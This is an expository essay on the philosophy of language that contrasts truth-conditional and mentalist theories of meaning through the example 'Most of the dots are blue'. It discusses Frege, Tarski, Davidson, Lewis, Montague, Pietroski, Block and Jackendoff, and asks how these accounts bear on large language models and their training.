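# Truth-conditional and cognitive accounts of meaning for AI language systems

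## What truth conditions, mental representations and language models are

Linguists and philosophers have given two main accounts of what a sentence's meaning is. On a truth-conditional account, the meaning is, or at least determines, the sentence's truth condition, which is what must be the case for the sentence to be true. On a mentalist account, meanings are representations in a speaker's mind, or instructions for building them, and two meanings can differ even when the truth conditions are the same. This disagreement is much older than present-day AI, but it has a new test case in large language models, which are computer systems that learn to continue text and that produce sentences readers find meaningful. Neither account obviously applies to them.

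### One sentence and 31 dots

The sentence "Most of the dots are blue" is true of a picture with 22 blue dots and 9 yellow ones. These numbers come from *Linguistic meanings as cognitive instructions*, an experimental study by Knowlton, Hunter and colleagues of how people understand "most" and "more". *Interface Transparency and the Psychosemantics of most*, by Lidz, Pietroski and colleagues, gives the sentence's truth condition, which is that the sentence is true if and only if there are more blue dots than dots that are not blue. The sentence would be false if the colours were swapped, or if there were 15 dots of each colour. The truth condition is the rule that sorts all possible pictures into those that make the sentence true and those that do not, so it stays the same even when the truth value changes from picture to picture.

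Someone who knows this rule may still have to choose how to apply it. A viewer might count the dots or estimate at a glance. Lidz and colleagues point out that a colour-blind viewer might ask a neighbour. That viewer would still be asking whether the blue dots outnumber the rest. Counting, estimating and asking a neighbour are all verification procedures, methods for finding out whether the sentence is true in a given situation.

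The truth condition also doesn't specify how a speaker mentally represents it. One speaker might think of the nine as the yellow dots, and another as what remains when 22 blue dots are subtracted from a total of 31. The sentence is true of the same pictures either way, so a theorist who cares only about truth conditions can treat the choice as a matter of notation. Knowlton and colleagues treat the two ways of thinking as rival hypotheses about what is in people's heads, and test them.

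Theorists differ in how far they take this. Classical semantics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) calls it, tries to explain how the meanings of a sentence's parts, together with the context, determine the information the sentence expresses and so its truth condition. The linguist and philosopher Paul Pietroski is furthest from this view. He holds that words as such do not refer to things and sentences as such do not have truth conditions. He accepts that people use sentences to say true things, but he thinks the meaning of an expression is an instruction for building a concept. The paper on "most" that he wrote with Lidz makes the weaker claim that speakers specify a truth condition in one particular way, and that this way of specifying it is part of the sentence's meaning. Evidence for the weaker claim is therefore not by itself evidence that sentences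 lack truth conditions.

### What a sentence means, and what makes it mean that

In *General Semantics* (1970), the philosopher David Lewis distinguished describing a language, as a system that links symbols with aspects of the world, from describing the psychological and social facts that make it the one a population uses. He wrote that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics". Semantic theories address the first topic and metasemantic theories address the second.

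The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the study of meaning to an anthropologist's study of table manners abroad. She can record which acts count as polite and which as rude, or she can ask what about these people makes them subject to these rules rather than others. The first task is like semantics and the second is like metasemantics. In the case of the dots, "it is true if and only if the blue dots outnumber the rest" answers the semantic question. The metasemantic question is why the word "blue" refers to blue things. If English speakers had always used that word for yellow, the same sentence would be false of the same picture.

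A theorist can combine answers to the two questions fairly freely. A truth-conditional theorist may be an externalist, who holds that reference (the relation between an expression and the thing or property it picks out) depends partly on causal and social history outside the speaker's head. Or she may explain reference by conceptual role, the pattern of inferences in which a concept takes part. Someone who complains that a language model has never seen a dot is making a metasemantic claim, that the model's words lack a fact that would have given them their meaning. A critic can make this claim whether she thinks that meaning would have been a truth condition or a representation.

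Writers on AI do not always distinguish semantic from metasemantic theories in the same way. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) lists truth-conditional semantics among "foundational" theories, which is another name for metasemantic ones. The encyclopedia classes it as a semantic theory.

### Vehicle and content

Representations similarly have two features, according to Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*. They are physically real, and so have causes and effects, and they have meaning. The physical state is called the vehicle, and what it represents is called the content. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a brain, according to the forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the vehicle might be the firing rate of certain neurons or a pattern of activity across a population of them.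 The post also applies the distinction to artificial networks. A program that classifies images may have internal states that represent dog heads, curves or fur. These are the contents, and the vehicles are features of the network.

Many different vehicles can have the same content. The word "Paris" and a street map of Paris both represent the city, though they look nothing alike. So even an exact description of a vehicle is not enough to establish what its content is, or whether it has any.

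Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, observe that machine-learning practitioners often apply "representation" to any internal pattern that correlates with some feature of the input. Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually require more, above all that the state can be wrong, which a mere correlate cannot be. If a viewer estimates that there are eight blue dots in a picture when there are not, something in her head misrepresents the picture because its content is false.

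The distinction also helps show where the two accounts disagree about "most". A truth-conditional theorist can treat "the yellow dots" and "all the dots less the blue ones" as, roughly, two vehicles for one number. A mentalist treats them as two meanings, so she counts as meaning some of what the truth-conditional theorist assigns to the vehicle.

### Two words that mislead

The terms "truth-conditional" and "mentalist" avoid an ambiguity in "representational", which has been applied to both kinds of account. Arai and Tsugawa use "representationalism" for the view that language mirrors the facts of the world, and they name truth-conditional semantics as a leading example. Egan uses the same word for the view that the human mind is an information-using system whose capacities depend on internal representations. Pietroski is an anti-representationalist in Arai and Tsugawa's sense, because he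 denies that words are tied to things, but a representationalist in Egan's, because he explains meaning by mental representations.

The word "grounded" entered the debate through the psychologist Stevan Harnad, who asked in 1990 how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains words with more Chinese words, so the learner never connects any of them to the things they refer to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates the problem for systems that compute with lists of numbers and identifies five senses of "grounding" in the literature.

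| Sense of "grounding" | What the expression connects to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | Things and properties in the world | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of perception and movement | "football" and the sound of a kicked ball |
| Relational | Other expressions | "bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | An understanding shared by speakers | Two people check that they mean the same dog |
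| Epistemic | Stored information | A diagnostic program looks up medical rules |

Some writers on AI also use the term "cognitively grounded" for accounts on which meaning depends on a mind's concepts, which is the mentalist position. Grounding in this sense requires neither a camera nor a link to any particular object, so a model could have it while lacking other kinds of grounding.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's problem. They object that sensorimotor grounding, Harnad's own solution, ties one representation to another inside the same system. If the word "blue" connects to a stored visual impression, we still have to explain what makes it an impression of blue things. The argument shows that adding perception leaves the original question unanswered, not that perception is useless for reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) keeps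 the five senses of grounding and tries to explain how relational grounding could lead to referential grounding. It argues that if a model's words refer, they do so because people's use of words for things has left traces in the relations among words, which training can turn into stable numerical relations.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers and joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, gives the example "the cat sat on the mat", which is six tokens if each word counts as one. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer recomputes these lists using the surrounding tokens, so "play" gets different numbers in "the children play" and "theatrical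 play". The list a layer computes for a token is called an activation. The network uses the last layer's activations to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs again.

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights so that text which people actually wrote becomes more probable. The quantity they minimise, the next-token loss, is the negative logarithm of that product:

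L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the actual token at position t in the training text, and P is the probability the model assigned to it given the preceding tokens. With natural logarithms, a token assigned a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one assigned 0.05 adds about 3. The formula includes the text and the model's probabilities but has no term for dots.

Suppose a publisher prints 1,000 puzzle pages, each with a picture of 22 blue dots and 9 yellow ones. The caption on 700 pages is "Most of the dots are blue", but a misprint on the other 300 has changed "blue" to "yellow". A language model is trained on the captions but not the pictures. If it gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 and "yellow" 0.3, its average loss on the final word is 0.61. If it gives "blue", the true word, 0.99 and "yellow" 0.01, its average loss is 1.39. Training therefore pushes the model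 towards probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which match the frequencies of the words in the captions, including the misprints. If the pictures had shown 9 blue dots and 22 yellow ones, the 700 "blue" captions would be false, but the losses would be the same.

The example is artificial, since the model gets no clue about which pages carry the misprint. In ordinary text, the true continuation is often the likely one. For example, Schüle has a model continue "what is the capital of France?" with "Paris". If a passage states how many dots there are of each colour, a network that works out which colour is in the majority will usually predict the next word better than one that does not. Low loss coincides with true predictions to the extent that writers are reliable and the text contains the relevant facts.

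The loss function alone, then, does not establish the limits of the trained model. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, whom Arai and Tsugawa quote, holds that a language model has no notion of truth or falsehood because it lacks the means to exercise such concepts as people do. He may be right, but his claim needs other evidence. Developers train a network to predict tokens, but inferring from this that it does nothing else is what Millière and Buckner call the "redescription fallacy". The training objective shaped the network, but what the network came to compute is a separate, empirical question.

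Nor does training stop there. The first stage yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on example answers, on human preferences and on problems whose results a program can check. For preferences, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score them. Arai and Tsugawa give its loss, which for a single pair of answers is

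−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where r is the score and σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer pulls ahead. Developers then adjust the language model to earn high scores without straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

This formula does not include truth either, but a person who compares "most of the dots are blue" with "most of the dots are yellow" can look at the picture. The facts can therefore affect training through her judgement, as they could not through the puzzle captions. However, if she prefers a confident error to a hesitant truth, the reward model learns to score the error higher. Researchers disagree about how much this stage changes. Schüle thinks that it mainly steers the output and leaves the model's semantic abilities largely as they were, and he points to earlier models that showed similar abilities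 without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider it a main reason to think that some models' internal states are about the world. Their argument depends on whether training can give such states a standard of correctness.

This history raises two questions about a language model. The first is which account of meaning fits it, if either does. A truth-conditional theorist has to establish whether the model's words refer, and on an externalist view that may depend more on where the words came from than on anything inside the model. A mentalist has to establish what is inside the model and whether it resembles what is in people's minds. The second question is which tests could show any of this. Psychologists infer how people represent "most" from their choices, memory and errors. Researchers can give language models similar tasks, and can also read and change their activations, but a test designed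 for people looking at dots may measure something else in a network trained to predict text.

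## The case that meaning is truth conditions

The truth-conditional account grew out of work on logic. In 1892 the German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished the reference of an expression from its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in sense because they present the planet in different ways. Frege applied the distinction to whole sentences. If we replace "the morning star" with "the evening star" in an ordinary sentence, the sense changes but the truth value doesn't, and Frege concluded that the truth value is what the sentence refers to. He called the sense of a sentence a thought, meaning something that many people can grasp, not an event in one person's mind.

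In the 1930s the logician Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for the artificial languages of logic. Such a definition specifies what the simple expressions apply to and gives a rule for each way of combining them. For example, "A and B" is true if and only if A is true and B is true. Tarski required the definition to yield, for every sentence of the language, a statement of the form "s is true if and only if p", where p translates s. He doubted that anyone could do this for everyday language, which he thought too irregular and too prone to paradox.

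In *Truth and Meaning*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (1967) asked how people who know a limited vocabulary and a limited set of rules can understand an unlimited number of sentences. As a model for an answer, he gave a small theory with two rules. "Annette" refers to Annette, and "the father of" followed by a name or description refers to the father of whoever that name or description picks out. These rules settle the reference of "the father of the father of Annette" and every longer phrase built the same way, without treating the meaning of "the father of" as an entity. Davidson preferred this model to assigning a meaning to each word and saying that the meaning of "flies", applied to the meaning of "Theaetetus", yields the meaning of "Theaetetus flies". He objected that the second approach tells us nothing about what the sentence means.

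Davidson proposed that a definition of truth in Tarski's style does the same for sentences. If it states what must be the case for each sentence to be true, and derives each statement from the sentence's parts, it does what a theory of meaning should do. One difficulty is that "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green" is correct, since both halves are true, but doesn't give the meaning of "snow is white". Davidson answered that a theory has to get every sentence right using the same rules. A rule that connected "white" with green things would give the wrong result for "That is white" said of a white egg. He thought that if a theory with the odd result still got all the other sentences right, it would leave out nothing essential to meaning.

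### Truth in every possible case

Lewis reached the same conclusion in a different way, by asking what a meaning does. He answered that a sentence's meaning determines whether the sentence is true in various possible states of affairs, at various times and places, and for various speakers. He called a package of such factors an index, and he called the function from indices to truth values the sentence's intension. The sentence's actual truth value is its extension. For the sentence about the dots, the intension is the rule that sorts the possible pictures.

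Possible cases matter even for ordinary adjectives. Suppose that all the Communists in some country are Maoists and all the Maoists are Communists. The alleged Communists and the alleged Maoists may still be different people. Lewis concluded that "alleged" operates on a noun's intension, since the set of people the noun actually applies to doesn't determine whom the full phrase applies to.

The logician Richard Montague was working on a similar system. In *Universal grammar* (1970), he saw no important theoretical difference between natural languages and those of logicians, and held that the basic aim of semantics is to characterise truth and entailment. He paired each rule for joining expressions with a rule for joining their meanings. He treated only a fragment of English, and admitted that nobody yet had an adequate theory of a whole language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of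 Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011), he considered the study of language part of mathematics, not psychology.

### Deriving the truth condition of "most"

In the notation used here, |X| is the number of things in a set X, X ∩ Y is the set of things in both X and Y, and X − Y is the set of things in X but not in Y. The truth condition of "Most of the dots are blue" then follows in five steps.

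1. "The dots" contributes D, the set of dots in the picture.
2. "Blue" contributes B, the set of blue things. "Are" adds nothing of its own here.
3. "Most" contributes a relation between two sets. It holds between X and Y when |X ∩ Y| > |X − Y|.
4. "Most of the dots" puts D in the place of X. The result is a condition that a set Y meets when |D ∩ Y| > |D − Y|.
5. "Are blue" puts B in the place of Y, so the sentence is true if and only if |D ∩ B| > |D − B|.

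In words, the blue dots outnumber the dots that are not blue. A picture supplies the numbers, but the derivation needs none of them.

Treating "most" as a relation between sets avoids a problem that would arise if it were analysed like "every". Logicians usually render "every dot is blue" as "for every thing, if it is a dot, it is blue", where the "if" clause counts as true of anything that isn't a dot. On the same analysis, "most of the dots are blue" would mean "for most things, if it is a dot, it is blue". In a room with 1,000 things, including 31 dots that are all yellow, the clause would be true of the 969 other things, so the sentence would come out true although no dot was blue. The relation gives the right result because it compares the blue dots only with the other dots.

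Step 4 reflects an idea of Montague's. He took "John" to stand for the set of John's properties and "every man" for the set of properties that every man has. "Most of the dots" then stands for the set of properties that most of the dots have, and the sentence is true if being blue is one of them. This gives very different noun phrases the same sort of meaning, so a single rule can join them with "and" or "but", as in "most but not all".

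The derivation also extends to sentences a reader has probably never seen. In "Most of the dots that touch a yellow dot are blue", the added clause replaces D with a smaller set, the dots that touch a yellow dot, and the remaining steps stay the same. A theory of this form therefore offers a possible explanation of how speakers understand new sentences. This is the argument from compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine.

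However, the argument supports composition more strongly than truth conditions. Lewis noted that his way of combining meanings would work whatever the basic meanings were, even if they were ideas in someone's head. A mentalist can use the same five steps to describe how a speaker builds a complex concept. To show that the argument favours truth conditions, a defender needs to point to something that follows from the particular contents of the steps.

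### What follows from what

Entailment is a better candidate. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every case where the first is. The meaning given to "most" lets us work out which inferences are valid. "Most of the dots are dark blue" entails "Most of the dots are blue", because every dark blue dot is blue, so there are at least as many blue dots as dark blue ones. "Most of the dots are blue" does not entail "Most of the large dots are blue", since the 22 blue dots might all be small and the 9 yellow ones large.

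Less obvious entailments follow too. Suppose most of the 31 dots are blue and most are large. Then at least 16 are blue and at least 16 are large. That makes 32, one more than there are dots, so at least one dot is both blue and large. A list of paired synonyms would not explain why this inference works for "most" and fails for "some".

Entailment also helps to explain a fact about grammar. English speakers accept "No man ever walks" but not "Most men ever walk". In 1980 the linguist William Ladusaw proposed that words such as "ever" need an expression that permits inferences from a larger set to a smaller one. "No man walks" entails "No man walks slowly", but "Most men walk" does not entail "Most men walk slowly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later researchers had to refine the proposal, and that many have regarded it as a great success for formal semantics. It supports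 the truth-conditional view because a theory built to describe truth also explained which sentences people find acceptable. A mentalist could reply that the explanation works only if speakers grasp these entailments in some way. That is probably true, but the mentalist would still be using truth conditions to describe what speakers grasp.

### What a listener learns

The third argument starts from what people use language for. Suppose a viewer looks at a picture and tells a friend in another room, "Most of the dots are blue." The friend already knows that there are 31 dots, so before hearing this she has 32 possibilities for the number of blue ones, from 0 to 31. If she trusts the viewer, she can now exclude the 16 from 0 to 15. She can decide how to bet on the colour of a dot chosen at random, although she doesn't know how the viewer found out.

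Truth conditions explain this exchange directly, because the information is that the actual case is one in which the sentence is true. An account that doesn't specify the cases in which the sentence is true leaves this information out. Lewis therefore held that translating a sentence into another code does not give its meaning.

Davidson approached the same connection with the world by considering someone interpreting an unknown language. The interpreter can sometimes tell that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing what it means. She notes the circumstances and tries to match the speaker's sentence with one of her own that is true in them. If the speaker accepts a sentence for 22 blue dots and 9 yellow ones and rejects it when the colours are swapped, "Most of the dots are blue" is a reasonable first guess. If he also accepts it for 15 of each, he may mean "at least half", or he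 may have misjudged the picture. The interpreter cannot settle what he means without assumptions about what he believes, so Davidson required her to assume that he is mostly right and mostly consistent.

Davidson's method lets one person learn the truth conditions of another's sentences from public evidence. However, it cannot distinguish between two ways of specifying the same truth condition, which matters for "most". Both will fit equally well with the sentences the speaker accepts and rejects, and Davidson's evidence includes nothing else about how the speaker arrives at those answers.

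### Sentences that are true in all the same cases

Some sentences that are true in exactly the same cases seem to differ in meaning. "Most of the dots are blue" and "Fewer than half of the dots are not blue" have the same intension, but someone might accept the first and hesitate over the second. The problem is worst for sentences that cannot be false. "Snow is white or it isn't" and "Grass is green or it isn't" are both true in every case, so if meanings were intensions, the two sentences would mean the same thing.

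Lewis thought that result absurd, so he defined a meaning as a tree containing the intensions of the whole sentence and of each of its parts, down to single words. On this definition, the sentences about snow and grass differ in meaning because "snow" and "grass" have different intensions. The sentences with "most" and "fewer than half" also differ, since they have different parts. Later philosophers have called contents of this kind structured propositions.

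This solution makes a double negation always differ in meaning from the plain statement, and Lewis acknowledged that this might distinguish meanings too finely. In other cases, the solution doesn't distinguish them finely enough. "Woodchuck" and "groundhog" name the same species, so if they have the same intension, "John believes that Phil is a groundhog" means the same as "John believes that Phil is a woodchuck", even though John might accept one and reject the other. Some theorists therefore add impossible cases, in which a groundhog is not a woodchuck. Others change the account of entailment so that two sentences can entail each other without having the same meaning. Montague suggested a way of separating logical equivalence from synonymy but did not work it out.

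All of these proposals keep meaning tied to truth, but Lewis's stops at single words. If "most" has no meaningful parts, its tree has one node, and that node contains only a function. Lewis used "function" in the mathematician's sense, in which the pairing of inputs with outputs is all that counts. A speaker who finds the number of yellow dots by subtraction relies on a different inequality:

|D ∩ B| > |D| − |D ∩ B|

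For any finite number of dots, this inequality holds exactly when |D ∩ B| > |D − B|. On Lewis's account, she means the same by "most" as a speaker who compares the two sets directly. Montague translated English into logical formulas, but only for convenience, and any equivalent formula would have worked. Experiments on how people specify "most" therefore concern a difference that is not a difference in meaning on either theory.

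### What "London" refers to

The derivation assumed that words pick out things or sets of things. The linguist Noam Chomsky argues that ordinary names do not. People call London polluted, unhappy or expensive, and they can imagine tearing it down and rebuilding it a hundred miles away. They seem to be talking about air, people, prices, buildings and a place, but the place would not move with the buildings. Chomsky doubts that any one thing in the world could be all of these. He concludes that people use "London" to refer, but that the word itself refers to nothing. Pietroski uses such cases to argue that sentences do not have truth conditions.

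One reply is that "London" is polysemous, meaning it has several related senses, and that context selects among them. A speaker giving directions means the place, and one discussing an election means the people. This works when each use needs only one sense, but "London is on the Thames and elects its own mayor" uses the name once and apparently needs two. The same construction with a plainly ambiguous word sounds like a bad joke, as in "The bank was muddy and charged high fees". So the defender has to say either that the two descriptions can apply to different senses of one word, or that a city is a single, complicated thing with a location, buildings and a population.

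Davidson's approach suggests a more modest reply. He held that a theory of truth should show how sentences are put together and need not analyse each word. It can state that "Bardot is good" is true if and only if Bardot is good, without explaining goodness. Similarly, it could state that "London" refers to London. Anything strange about London remains strange on the right-hand side of this rule, but the theory need not explain it. Chomsky would answer that this assumes there is such a thing to refer to, which he denies.

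Defenders of truth conditions could also retreat, less attractively, to truth in a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the models of Montague's semantics as reality "as conceived by language". In such a model, every part of some water can count as water, although this is physically false, and London could count as one object. But if the theory gives only truth in a model, it no longer explains how the friend in the other room learned something about real dots. Chomsky's examples do show that a word doesn't simply label a ready-made object, but they give less reason to doubt that a particular remark about London's air is true or false.

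### Whether sentences or thoughts are true

The sentence "Most of the dots are blue" doesn't specify which dots. Two people looking at different pictures can both say it, and one can be right while the other is wrong. Some philosophers infer that sentences only provide clues, which the listener combines with what she knows about the situation to build a complete thought. On their view, this thought, not the sentence, has a truth condition.

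Davidson responded by making truth a relation between a sentence, a speaker and a time. "I am tired", spoken by a person at a given time, is true if and only if that person is tired at that time. Montague similarly made the meaning of an expression depend on both a possible world and a context of use. Lewis's indices include the speaker, the audience, the objects someone is pointing at and the earlier conversation. He remarked that including an unnecessary item does no harm, but leaving out a necessary one makes the theory inadequate.

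Critics doubt that any fixed list is long enough, because almost any piece of background knowledge can affect which dots a speaker has in mind. The defender can concede this for many sentences and still hold that the words constrain the result, because whichever dots the speaker means, the sentence is true only if the blue ones outnumber the rest. The sentence's own meaning is then a rule that takes a context to a truth condition. This is a real concession to Pietroski, but truth conditions keep a role in the account, since the critics too explain what a listener has understood by saying when her thought would be true.

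Sentences that are not statements need separate treatment. In 1967, Davidson listed questions and commands among unsolved problems, along with adverbs, sentences about beliefs, and words such as "water". Semanticists have since analysed questions through their answers. On one analysis, "Are most of the dots blue?" divides the possible pictures into those for which the answer is yes and those for which it is no.

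### Granting the representations

A defender of these arguments can accept that speakers have mental representations. Frege compared the reference of a name to the moon seen through a telescope, its sense to the image inside the telescope, and a person's own idea to the image on the retina. Each observer has a different retinal image, but they can all use the image in the telescope. Frege thus accepted that people have private ideas but denied that these ideas are the meanings of their words.

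Lewis's division of topics also allows that mental representations may help to explain why "most" has its meaning without being that meaning. Even an account of understanding a language need not identify meanings with mental representations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, Davidson claimed that his kind of theory models a significant part of what someone knows when she understands a language. Two people can know the same thing and store it differently, as two pupils can both know that 22 and 9 make 31 when one has memorised it and the other counts on his fingers.

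If all English speakers specified "most" in the same way, out of several equivalent ways, a strict defender of the truth-conditional view could call this a universal fact about psychology. A follower of Frege could call it a difference in sense, which is finer than truth conditions but still not mental. Both answers are consistent, but they become harder to maintain if the shared specification explains how people learn, use and combine the word and the truth condition alone does not.

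## The case that meaning is something in the mind

Mentalists hold that truth conditions leave out something that helps explain what people do. The philosopher Ned Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares the sentences "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". When Block is the speaker, the sentences are either both true or both false. If he believed the first, he would jump, but he might believe the second and stand still if he had forgotten who he is. Two people who each think "I am in danger of being run over" will both jump, though they are thinking about different people. We can therefore predict the jump from how the thinker represents the person in danger.

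Lewis has a partial answer, since his indices include a speaker. "I" refers to a different person when the speaker changes, while "Ned Block" still refers to Block, so the two sentences have different intensions. But two names for one person raise the same difficulty for him as "woodchuck" and "groundhog". Cicero and Tully were the same man, but someone who knows only that Cicero orates cannot use that knowledge to answer a question about Tully.

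In linguistics, the mentalist approach goes back to *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), where Chomsky urged linguists to study the system in a speaker's mind. Until then, according to the linguist Ray Jackendoff's *Précis of Foundations of Language* (2003), most linguists who considered what language is treated it as an abstraction, or located it in texts or in a community. Theorists have since applied the mentalist approach to meaning in several ways, four of which give quite different accounts of the sentence "Felix is a cat". On a truth-conditional account, the sentence is true if and only if Felix belongs to the set of cats.

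### Conceptual structures

Jackendoff holds that a meaning is a conceptual structure, a mental representation with its own parts and rules of combination. The philosopher Steven Gross, in *The nature of semantics*, describes the project as the study of these structures and how they connect to other structures, including those behind grammar and pronunciation. The structure for "Felix is a cat" classifies a represented individual as an instance of a represented type. Jackendoff assigns the look of a cat to a separate spatial representation, and the link between this and the conceptual structure lets a speaker recognise a cat by sight.

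Conceptual structures help explain some patterns in vocabulary. English uses the same verb in "The cat went from the kitchen to the garden," "The cat went from thin to fat" and "The old man's house went to the cat," though only the first sentence describes movement. Jackendoff, developing an idea of the linguist Jeffrey Gruber, proposes that the conceptual structures of all three sentences contain the same element, GO, applied to places, properties and possessions. A theorist can state each sentence's truth condition correctly without explaining why English uses one verb for all three.

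Jackendoff holds that people refer to things in the world as they conceive of it. He rejects theories that link words directly to outside objects. Gross discusses two of his objections, that natural science cannot explain how a mental state is about an object and that such theories rely on a suspect notion of an object. Gross thinks Jackendoff's position rests partly on questionable philosophical assumptions.

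Ordinary mistakes are also hard to explain on this view. Suppose one neighbour takes Felix for a cat and another takes him for a small fox. Felix would be a cat in the world as the first neighbour conceives of it and a fox in the world as the second does. One of them is wrong about the animal in the garden, but to say so we have to talk about that animal as well as the two conceptions of it. Jackendoff can reply that we only talk about the animal as we ourselves conceive of it, but this doesn't tell us which neighbour is wrong.

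### Roles in thought

According to conceptual role semantics, a representation's meaning is its role in perception, inference and decision, including the effects it would have in circumstances that never arise. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) presents this as an extension of the older view that a word's meaning is its use, broadened to include uses inside the head.

Block illustrates a role with the mental sentence FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The arrow means "if … then" because of how this sentence interacts with others. It tends to produce FELIX IS AN ANIMAL when combined with FELIX IS A CAT, and FELIX IS NOT A CAT when combined with FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL. If the thinker wonders whether Felix is an animal, the sentence tends to start a search for FELIX IS A CAT.

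The conceptual role of CAT is what it contributes to the roles of all the sentences that contain it. Seeing whiskers and a tail may lead someone to think that Felix is a cat, and that thought may lead her to infer that he can purr, or to shut the door of the room where she keeps a canary. Such causes and effects are part of the role, but most others are not. Block compares conceptual role to the culinary role of herring, which includes how people cook and eat the fish but not whether it amuses penguins.

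This account explains how people learn words that can't be defined independently of one another. Block points out that physics students cannot learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" from definitions in other terms, because no such definitions exist. They learn to use the words together by solving problems. The account also works for logical words. To mean "and" by a symbol is, roughly, to find it compelling to infer "p and q" from p and q, and to infer p from "p and q".

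Block offers conceptual roles as an answer to the metasemantic question, so a truth-conditional semanticist could accept them as part of the explanation of why "cat" applies to cats. She would resist his further suggestion that a word's role is one component of its meaning.

The role of a thought cannot be the only component of its meaning, because thoughts with the same role can be about different things. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is XYZ instead of H₂O. Block imagines that his trousers catch fire beside a swimming pool while the same thing happens to his double on Twin Earth. Both think that water puts out fires, and both jump in. The shared role of their thoughts explains why both jump, but the thoughts are about different liquids.

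Block proposes that meaning has two factors. The internal factor is an expression's conceptual role, and the external factor connects the expression to what it refers to, perhaps through a causal chain. If Twin Earth had an unrelated species that looked and behaved just like cats, "cat" would have the same role there as on Earth but a different reference. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same reference but different roles.

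The philosopher Gilbert Harman prefers a single factor, with roles that extend beyond the head to the things people see and handle. Block replies that Harman's roles must also include a thinker's normal surroundings, the knowledge of experts and perhaps causal chains into the past. He suspects that his theory and Harman's then differ only in wording.

### Instructions for building concepts

Pietroski's *Conjoining Meanings* (2018) argues that meanings are instructions for accessing and assembling concepts, rather than the concepts themselves or the sets of things that words apply to. His *Précis of Conjoining Meanings* (2020) gives the example of "green bottle", an instruction to access one concept via "bottle", access another via "green", and conjoin the results. "Cat" is likewise an instruction to access a concept from a certain address in memory, and "Felix is a cat" is a longer instruction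 for building a complete thought.

The extra step allows for polysemy, because one address can hold several concepts. A zoologist uses "cat" for a family that includes lions, but a landlord who allows each tenant one cat means a domestic cat. Pietroski thinks almost all words are polysemous. "Window" can describe an opening in a wall, the glass that fills it, or the gap in an envelope that shows the address. A truth-conditional theorist can say that context determines which use is meant, as with "London", but Pietroski's theory also identifies the shared address as what stays the same across the uses.

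Pietroski also tries to explain why some sentences lack meanings they could easily have had. "A reporter phoned a solicitor from a small town" can mean that the solicitor was from a small town or that the call was. It cannot mean that the reporter was, although that would be a good truth condition. On his account, "phoned a solicitor" builds a concept of events that has no place for the person who phones, so "from a small town" can restrict the events or the solicitor but not the reporter. A theory on which any function can be a meaning does not explain why the third reading is missing. But a truth-conditional theorist could adopt Pietroski's restrictions, so the example supports limits on how meanings combine more than it counts against truth conditions.

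Two of Pietroski's other arguments directly challenge the idea that sentences have truth conditions. One uses the sentence "My favorite sentence is not true". If this is the speaker's favourite sentence, it is true if and only if it isn't, and Pietroski concludes that we shouldn't assume that sentences have truth conditions. However, he accepts that people use sentences to build thoughts that may be true or false, and a similar paradox seems to arise for a thought about itself.

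The other argument concerns adverbs. On an analysis that goes back to Davidson, "Alvin chased Theodore gleefully" is true if there was an event that was both a chasing of Theodore by Alvin and gleeful. Pietroski imagines two chipmunks running round a tree, each chasing the other, Alvin with glee and Theodore without. If there was only one event, the analysis implies that it was both gleeful and not gleeful. A defender can reply that there were two chasings in one place, but Pietroski thinks this kind of reply becomes implausible as the examples multiply. He keeps the analysis as a description of how speakers understand the sentence, but drops the claim that it also describes what happened round the tree.

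On his view, "cat" refers to nothing, though a speaker can use it to access a concept that applies to cats. Twin Earth is no problem for this view, because speakers on the two planets can follow the same instruction for "water" and end up with concepts of different liquids, just as two cooks can follow the same recipe for apple pie with different apples.

### Concepts from perception and action

These accounts leave open what concepts are made of. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed in 1999 that concepts come from perception and action. When someone meets a cat, she attends to parts of the experience, such as its shape, its purr or the feel of stroking its fur, and her memory records the accompanying brain activity. Records of many cats build up into what Barsalou calls a simulator. To understand "Felix is a cat", she uses the simulator to re-enact some of these experiences and applies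 the result to Felix. On this account, the meaning of "cat" is the ability to produce such simulations. They vary with the situation, so she might simulate a cat at the vet's differently from one stalking a bird.

The theory predicts that people use their perceptual systems to understand words. In 2003, Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou found that people were slower to confirm that a blender can be loud after confirming that cranberries can be tart than after confirming that leaves can rustle. Switching from taste to sound apparently took time. Truth-conditional accounts don't predict this delay. But listeners might first understand a sentence in some non-perceptual form and then imagine what it describes. The imagery would then accompany the meaning without being part of it.

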